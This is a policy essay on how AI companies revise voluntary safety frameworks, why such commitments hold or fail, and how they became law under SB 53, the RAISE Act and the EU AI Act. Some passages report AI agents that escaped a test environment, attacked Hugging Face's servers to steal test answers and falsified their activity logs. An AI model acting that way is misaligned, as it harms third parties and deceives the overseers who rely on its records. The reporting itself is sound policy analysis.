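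Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless. The policy had always allowed revisions. But if a company can withdraw a promise to stop before it has to keep it, the promise is much weaker than most readers would have assumed.

### What changed without an announcement

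Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publicly explained their best-known changes. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how many smaller changes companies had not explained. The September 2026 study covers the 12 developers that published safety frameworks after the 2024 summit in Seoul. Zhu collected nine companion documents and 43 versions of the frameworks, including files that companies had replaced without a new version number. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions, and the study compares 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

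For each comparison, the study listed the commitments in the older text and matched each to its counterpart in the newer one. A commitment was any statement in which the company committed itself to a practice, however weakly. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, but rewording a sentence without changing its force did not.

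Finally, the study checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and put it in one of three groups:

- **Announced:** someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.
- **Partially announced:** the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change.
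- **Silent:** the account did not identify the change at all.

xAI published no account of its revisions, so its four pairs do not count towards the rates of disclosure. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 silent. Zhu calculates two rates. The strict one treats partial announcements as silent:

(118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

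The lenient one does not:

118 ÷ 392 = 30%

| Versions compared | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
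| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI drafts, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

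Some of the changes were substantial:

| Company | Before | After | Did the company announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for faster AI progress, with "2x" the 2020–2024 rate as an example | The same threshold measured against "historical rates", with no number | Partially; it said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
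| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Partially; it mentioned "adjusting" the schedule |
| Anthropic | Keep a list of further capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | No such commitment | No |
| xAI | Deploy a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a particular test | General criteria for acceptable risk | It published no account |

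Zhu reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, that share falls to 48%. Meta, for example, loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models but added 57 commitments in the same revision. New commitments do not necessarily make up for lost ones, since a promise to hold a meeting does not replace a promise not to release a model.

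Under the strict standard, companies did not fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem to mention the commitments they loosen about as often as the ones they tighten, but to describe the loosened ones more vaguely. Zhu does not conclude that companies meant to hide anything. The staff who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

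Marked-up copies, or redlines, remove most of the difficulty of finding what changed. Anthropic has published five, but none for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu found that the redline for the small update that followed showed all five material changes. In its written summaries of the same update, Anthropic called the changes "mostly clarificatory" and fully announced only three.

The figures are less certain than they look. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classification and most of the checking, and no person other than Zhu classified the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or partially announced. Rechecking the disputed cases reduced the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments reduces the strict rate to 49%.

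Zhu does not compare the 64% figure with other industries, so it may or may not be unusual. The method also gives every material change equal weight, whether a company drops a promise to delete a dangerous model or holds a meeting less often. It measures only what companies wrote, and a developer could weaken a commitment's wording without changing its practice, or keep the wording and ignore it.

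### Correction or retreat?

Companies reply that a revision can fix a bad promise. They wrote the first frameworks for models that nobody had built yet, so some details were bound to be wrong. Anthropic, for example, originally promised a full assessment every three months, but later extended the interval to as much as six because frequent deadlines left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Keeping the original promise might have made the assessments worse.

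This kind of correction fixes a specific fault and preserves the purpose of the promise. The new assessment schedule, for example, still required assessments. Google DeepMind's removal of "2x" is harder to defend as a correction, because the threshold is now harder for outsiders to interpret. The number may have implied false precision, but the company could have said so instead of calling the new definitions sharper.

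On 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This may be right, but a company that relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it should expect suspicion. Anthropic could have avoided some of that suspicion by showing when and why staff first proposed the change.

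The February 2026 revision of the RSP looks better timed. Anthropic made the change before reaching the levels it thought unachievable, explained the main points at length, and did not obviously need the revision to release a particular model. Admitting that it would not keep the old promise was more honest than defining the higher safeguards so loosely that any company would pass. Anthropic says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

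Even so, the revision is more of a retreat than a correction. The old policy already required Anthropic to stop if it could not build adequate safeguards, so evidence that the highest safeguards are out of reach does not show that the promise to pause was flawed. Anthropic's better argument is that if it stopped alone, it would leave AI development to less careful companies. That may be a good reason not to stop, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

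## Why do voluntary commitments hold or fail?

Companies tend to keep voluntary commitments that require little sacrifice or protect their own business, and to break or rewrite those that would let a rival get ahead. Simple incentives would produce this pattern, and studies of the chemical industry largely confirm it. Critics of AI ethics offer other explanations, arguing that AI development lacks the institutions that make ethical principles work in medicine, and that companies adopt principles mainly to avoid real restrictions.

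### What medicine has and AI lacks

Many AI ethics documents set out principles similar to those of medical ethics: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warns that this similarity should not reassure us, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: common aims, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for applying principles, and legal and professional accountability.

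Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Someone who builds software for insurers has no equivalent of a patient. The insurer, the applicants and the software company's shareholders want different things, and the company's main duty is to its shareholders. Hospitals have budgets too, but strict regulation limits how far they can put money before patients.

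Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, often in response to scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their decisions affect. They can endorse "fairness" while meaning different things by it, and the disagreement appears only when they have to build something.

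In a hospital, ethics committees, written policies and earlier cases turn a principle such as autonomy into rules that staff can follow. There are methods for building values into software design, but researchers had tried them mainly in universities, which are more receptive to them than businesses are. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose their licence, whereas a programmer expelled by a professional body can usually keep working.

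This comparison helps explain why AI principles are weak in general, but not why some companies keep promises that others drop. Engineers at both Anthropic and Google work without a licence, yet Anthropic gave up Pentagon business to keep its limits on weapons and surveillance, while Google withdrew its own pledge on them.

The four things also seem to differ in importance. Doctors already had a common aim and a long ethical tradition when the Tuskegee study began in 1932, yet American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for 40 years. Congress passed a law on research ethics only in 1974, after the press had exposed the study. Working in health care does not guarantee a shared aim among developers either. Corrêa and colleagues describe interviews at three Finnish healthcare start-ups, where one answer about responsibility was "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule."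 The interviewers had chosen health care because they expected ethics to get more attention there.

The evidence for accountability is better. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes helped only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. Mittelstadt therefore suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. A licence would give an engineer a reason to refuse a dangerous order, but executives usually decide whether to launch a product. Mittelstadt accepts that ethics must apply to businesses as well as to their employees.

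### The ethics-washing argument

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 sets of guidelines and concluded that such documents "most often" do not influence decisions about AI. Hagendorff argues that ethics has no means of enforcement, and that this weakness is part of its appeal to companies. An industry that writes its own guidelines suggests to legislators that it can govern itself. It can also calm its critics while continuing the practice they criticised.

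The guidelines mostly covered problems that engineers can work on. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines, and technical tools exist for all three. Only one document, the Montréal Declaration, addressed democratic control of AI. A company could follow most of the others without asking whether the public wanted its product.

This argument holds even if nobody lies. Signing a vague code takes a company very little effort and improves its reputation, so careless companies have as much reason to sign as careful ones. Outsiders then find it harder to tell them apart, and legislators see a whole industry that has promised to behave responsibly. A sincere company that signs can therefore help an insincere one avoid scrutiny.

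However, Hagendorff's approach is theoretical, and comparing documents doesn't provide enough evidence for a flat "no". The argument also predicts that companies will avoid promises that cost them money. Anthropic's spending on safeguards against biological weapons and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms are hard to reconcile with that prediction, though the vague wording of many other promises fits it better.

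Defenders of principles reply that a public statement can affect conduct without a formal penalty. Customers and employees come to expect the company to follow the statement, and staff who object to a project can quote it to their managers. A company that ignores its own principles looks hypocritical and can lose customers and recruits. Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon cloud contract in 2018 may be an example. Corrêa and colleagues quote two ethicists, Rességuier and Rodrigues, who believe that ethics has powerful teeth that AI ethics barely uses.

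Principles can work the way these replies describe, but the pressure is unreliable. Mittelstadt points out that the risk to a company's reputation matters only while the public is watching, and that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. A company can also avoid being called hypocritical by withdrawing the principle.

### When is a promise worth breaking?

A company has a financial reason to keep a promise when the gain from breaking it is smaller than the chance of getting caught times the loss if caught. For example, a hypothetical developer might promise three months of safety testing before each launch. Skipping the tests would earn it an extra $100 million, but if outsiders found out, it would lose $200 million in sales and legal costs.

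With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss in millions of dollars is:

0.3 × 200 = 60

That is less than the gain of 100, so the company breaks its promise. With a 60% chance, the expected loss is greater than the gain, and it keeps the promise:

0.6 × 200 = 120

The company breaks even at a 50% chance of detection. Auditors and whistleblowers can raise that chance, but detection won't deter the company if it would lose less than it gains by skipping the tests. If customers barely cared and the company stood to lose only $80 million, it would skip the tests even if it were certain to be caught.

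Managers may also dislike breaking their word. If they would give up $50 million to avoid doing so, the company keeps its promise even at a 30% chance of detection, since 60 + 50 is more than 100. Ethical principles could have an effect in this way without outside enforcement, though a new chief executive might care less about keeping the company's word.

AI companies have a further option, because they can usually rewrite a promise. Suppose that withdrawing the testing promise openly would cost $40 million in bad publicity. At a 60% chance of detection, the choices are then:

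| Choice | Result compared with keeping the promise, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0 |
| Break it secretly | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| Withdraw it openly, then skip the tests | 100 − 40 = 60 |

Better detection alone would therefore lead this company to withdraw the promise rather than keep it. The best-known reversals in AI, including Anthropic's on pausing and Google's on weapons, were open withdrawals of this kind. A company could make its promises harder to withdraw by agreeing to give a year's notice of any change or to get an outside body's consent.

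### A rule that neither company will follow alone

Now add a rival that has made the same promise. This table, also an illustration, shows each company's profit in millions of dollars before any penalty:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | Company 200, rival 200 | Company 50, rival 300 |
| **Company skips the tests** | Company 300, rival 50 | Company 150, rival 150 |

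The company gains 100 by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Its profit rises from 200 to 300 if the rival tests, and from 50 to 150 if the rival skips. The rival has the same incentive, so without a penalty both skip and earn 150 each, although each would have earned 200 if both had tested. Each company may therefore sincerely want a rule that binds them both, yet refuse to follow it alone. A 60% chance of losing 200 for skipping would be enough to make both test, because the expected loss of 120 exceeds the gain of 100.

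The penalty may also depend on what the rival does, because customers who are angry about a broken promise can punish a company more easily if a competitor has kept its own. Suppose the loss falls from 200 to 100 when both companies skip the tests. With a 60% chance of detection, the expected loss is then 60, less than the gain of 100. Each company would keep its promise if it expected the other to, and break it otherwise. Reliable information about competitors could then prevent a breach that neither company wanted. This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their safety promises depend on what other developers do.

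People inside the industry also describe competitive pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Anthropic had hoped to start a race to the top, in which companies would compete on safety. By September, Amodei had concluded that developers also needed to improve their models more slowly.

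In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. An industry-wide slowdown could help a leader keep its position, which is a good reason not to let that leader write the rules. The warning about the race can still be right, because even a leader can lose its position by slowing down alone.

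### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Competitors that would all benefit from a rule could try to agree on one, but antitrust law restricts such agreements. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported its proposals. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country.

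According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money. They say the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, and they accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety.

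Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in the September essay, asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law to begin.

A waiver had little political support. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose another way to structure safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to release products could easily go on to discuss prices.

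The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an agreement existed, because four executives can praise the same idea in public without agreeing to do anything. But the companies could not rely on good intentions as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and defended the ban by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety.

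Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because companies don't know in advance what a court will allow. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a method for testing models should be easier to defend than agreeing on a launch date, since it does not directly limit what customers can buy. Eleven days after the suit, companies still promised in the White House accord to meet regularly and write safety standards.

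A company can also slow down on its own. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment. Two months later, Anthropic revealed its own training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Competition therefore does not rule out a short pause by one company. Some pauses may even save a company money, if they prevent an accident that would cost more than the delay.

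### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

AI companies have made safety promises for only a few years, but other industries have a longer record. One of the most studied programmes is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989, five years after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another.

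A shared reputation gives companies a reason to act together. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. But a shared reputation also tempts companies to let others do the work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation, because the whole industry often suffers when one member fails.

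Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices. Each member set its own targets, as AI companies do in their safety frameworks, and assessed its own progress. The association could expel members but had not expelled any over the programme by the time of the first large study. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust rules, which limit the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

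That study was King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000. It covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, using the toxic emissions reports that American plants above a certain size must file. The data ran from 1987, three years before the programme took effect, to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Because a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They divided the amount emitted by the smallest spill that the government treated as an emergency, which was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for the alcohol. For 5,000 pounds of each, the scores are:

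Arsenic: 5,000 ÷ 1 = 5,000
Rubbing alcohol: 5,000 ÷ 5,000 = 1

They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did after 1990. In a separate comparison of total emissions, non-members' average yearly reduction was about 10.8 percentage points larger after the programme began than before. For members, the increase was smaller by 9.1 points:

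10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 percentage points

The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but Responsible Care members did not improve faster than other companies. A spokesperson could still have presented the drop as a success for the program.

The finding that members did worse is less certain. The gap in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. But King and Lenox found no evidence that membership had helped.

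Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimate that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it.

### Why the same programme reduced accidents

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that Responsible Care worked much better for safety. The study covered 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

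Members actually had more of these accidents than non-members, with about 1.6 a year for every 100 plants compared with 1.1. But companies with dangerous plants may have been more likely to join. To allow for this, the economists used a separate government rule on hazardous air pollutants. Companies that had to cut this pollution anyway could join Responsible Care at less extra cost, and the rule was unlikely to affect accidents directly. The method estimates how many accidents members would have had without the programme:

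4.31 without − 1.32 with = 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants

This is a 69% reduction. When the economists instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but its effect could be much smaller than 69%.

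Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, explain why self-regulation might have reduced accidents but not pollution. Chief executives had to sign yearly reports on safety and the environment, and at regional meetings executives from leading companies pressed laggards to improve. This drew managers' attention to safety, which they could often improve by reorganising work. Fewer accidents meant lower insurance and liability costs, and workers had an interest in safe plants. Reducing pollution often required expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the polluting chemicals, so a company could save money by continuing to emit them.

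The programme worked where members already had good reasons to do what it required. Outside checks may not add much. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents at members' plants. Certification could have had an effect too small for the study to detect, or have helped more with pollution, which the study did not examine.

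The American nuclear industry had stronger enforcement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to a government regulator. It twice shared its assessment of a plant with the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King concludes that effective programmes use outside pressure to discipline members, check compliance impartially and have a way to revise their rules.

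### How far the comparison applies to AI

Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, and a serious accident at one would hurt the others. But AI companies have to worry about losing customers to competitors while they fix safety problems, which was seldom a concern for American nuclear companies fixing a reactor. AI developers can also rewrite their safety frameworks within months, long before researchers could collect ten years of data on whether the old versions worked.

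Researchers also have less to measure in AI. King and Lenox could check members' claims because the law required plants to report emissions in pounds, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI companies publish test results, but they choose many of the tests themselves, and no common unit measures both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps hackers.

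The comparison with the chemical industry is probably most useful for its distinction between accidents and pollution. A developer whose chatbot gives a bank the wrong figures soon loses that customer, much as a chemical company loses money after an explosion. Bias against job applicants is more like pollution, because the people it harms are not the ones paying for the software. The Stanford survey of business leaders fits this pattern. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of organisations working on inaccuracy rose, while the number working on fairness fell.

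The most severe risks fit neither category well. A company would badly want to avoid causing a catastrophe, but it cannot lose more than it owns, however many people are hurt. Suppose the developer in the earlier illustration is worth $1 billion, and skipping its tests creates a 5% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it. Its expected loss in millions of dollars is:

0.05 × 1,000 = 50

A developer that skips the tests still earns 100, so the threat of bankruptcy alone would not make it keep its promise, even if the disaster would cost everyone else $1 trillion.

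## Do voluntary frameworks lead to regulation or replace it?

Voluntary frameworks have led to regulation in California, New York and the European Union, where lawmakers turned existing practices and principles into legal duties. At the US federal level, voluntary commitments have so far taken the place of a general AI law. Some statutes set a broad duty and rely on a voluntary code to describe one way to meet it.

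A company can also take on a legal duty without a new statute. If it breaks a public promise about safety, consumer-protection agencies may be able to treat the promise as deception.

### How company policies became California law

By 2025 several leading developers were voluntarily publishing frontier safety frameworks. The California Legislature called this an "industry best practice" in *SB 53* (2025) but found that some developers still disclosed too little to protect the public. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

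SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These large developers must:

- write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
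- publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

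The duty to comply is the biggest change. A developer that ignored its own framework used to risk only embarrassment and the anger of its customers and staff, but now the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation.

But the company still writes the framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". If a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the developer breaks the law by skipping the test. Skipping it would be legal if the framework said only that the developer "may" invite a laboratory. The developer can change the first wording to the second, as long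 as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

SB 53 therefore makes it more expensive to break a promise secretly but does little to stop a company from withdrawing one openly. It also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. The maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is small for a frontier developer. A company that gained $100 million by skipping its safety tests would keep $99 million after paying the maximum for one violation, though there might be several violations and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

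SB 53 is also narrow in subject. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of applicants falls outside that definition, so the law gave no legal force to most of the older ethics principles.

### New York and Illinois follow

According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*, California and New York were the first states to pass transparency laws for frontier developers. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice, since a developer is unlikely to write a different safety policy for each state.

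New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by then and publish a safety framework. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but that the public cannot obtain the reports through the state's records law. California's incident reports are confidential in the same way, though its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

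The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The final law lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state also started with almost no enforcement staff. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November, state attorney general Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

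### Europe's law and its voluntary code

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) also followed a voluntary text. Its preamble cites the seven principles that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019, including human oversight, privacy and accountability, and describes them as non-binding. The Act's articles turn some of these principles into legal duties. For example, providers of certain high-risk systems must design those systems so that people can oversee them.

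For general-purpose models, the Act uses a voluntary code differently. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

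These duties are too general to settle many of the questions a company's engineers face, such as which risks to test for and when to involve outsiders. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, answers some of them. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that decline have to show compliance by other adequate means.

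OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Part of that objection is reasonable, because a code that regulators use to judge compliance can impose work that no legislature voted for. But Meta still has to obey the Act, so by refusing it only gave up a convenient way to prove compliance. A company that refuses to join the White House accord has no such legal duties.

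The possible fines are also much larger than in the American states:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Report a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay", for models with systemic risk |
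| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, with power to fine from 2 August 2026 |

For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum in millions of euros would be:

0.03 × 20,000 = 600

Laws can also reward companies for following voluntary guidance, without requiring it, by making it part of a legal defence. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a few deliberate misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it finds a violation through its own internal review and otherwise substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. Colorado's legislature included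 a similar defence in its 2024 AI law but postponed the law before it was due to take effect.

SB 53 can turn voluntary federal guidance into a legal obligation. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. If it fails to do so, it violates California law, even if the guidance carries no federal penalty.

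### What changed once the laws applied?

The clearest changes so far are in developers' documentation. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The law therefore applies mainly to the compliance framework, and Anthropic can revise its better-known policy without changing its obligations under SB 53. Other leading developers also had fuller frameworks by mid-2026, but European deadlines may explain that as much as SB 53 does.

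In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first public accusation that a developer had violated it. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied the violation, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports. The company had rated the model as a high risk for hacking, and The Midas Project said the framework therefore called for extra protections in case the model acted against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that these protections were required only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

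OpenAI may be right about what it meant. Before SB 53, the dispute would have been about the company's good faith, but now a court could decide what the sentence requires. The dispute also shows how much a developer can gain from wording its commitments unclearly when they are legally enforceable.

Zhu's study of framework revisions points to another possible breach. xAI published no account of the material changes it made between December 2025 and June 2026, and by then SB 53 required large developers to justify such changes. A court might define "material" differently from Zhu, and it would first have to confirm that xAI and its affiliates passed the revenue threshold.

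The Hugging Face attack was a much more serious test of SB 53. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 agents took part, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

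That follows from how the law defines an incident. Most of the definition applies only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk causes actual harm. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. OpenAI's test was about hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but the state evidently saw it differently. The European code, by comparison, asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

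The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it and let outside researchers investigate. In this case voluntary disclosure worked better than the statute, but the investigation was limited. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted the researchers to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An investigator with legal powers would not have to accept such terms.

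At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Better evidence may come in 2027, when the state's first yearly reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints are due.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. An AI company that advertises careful safety testing but does not do it could meet that description, even if no law requires the testing.

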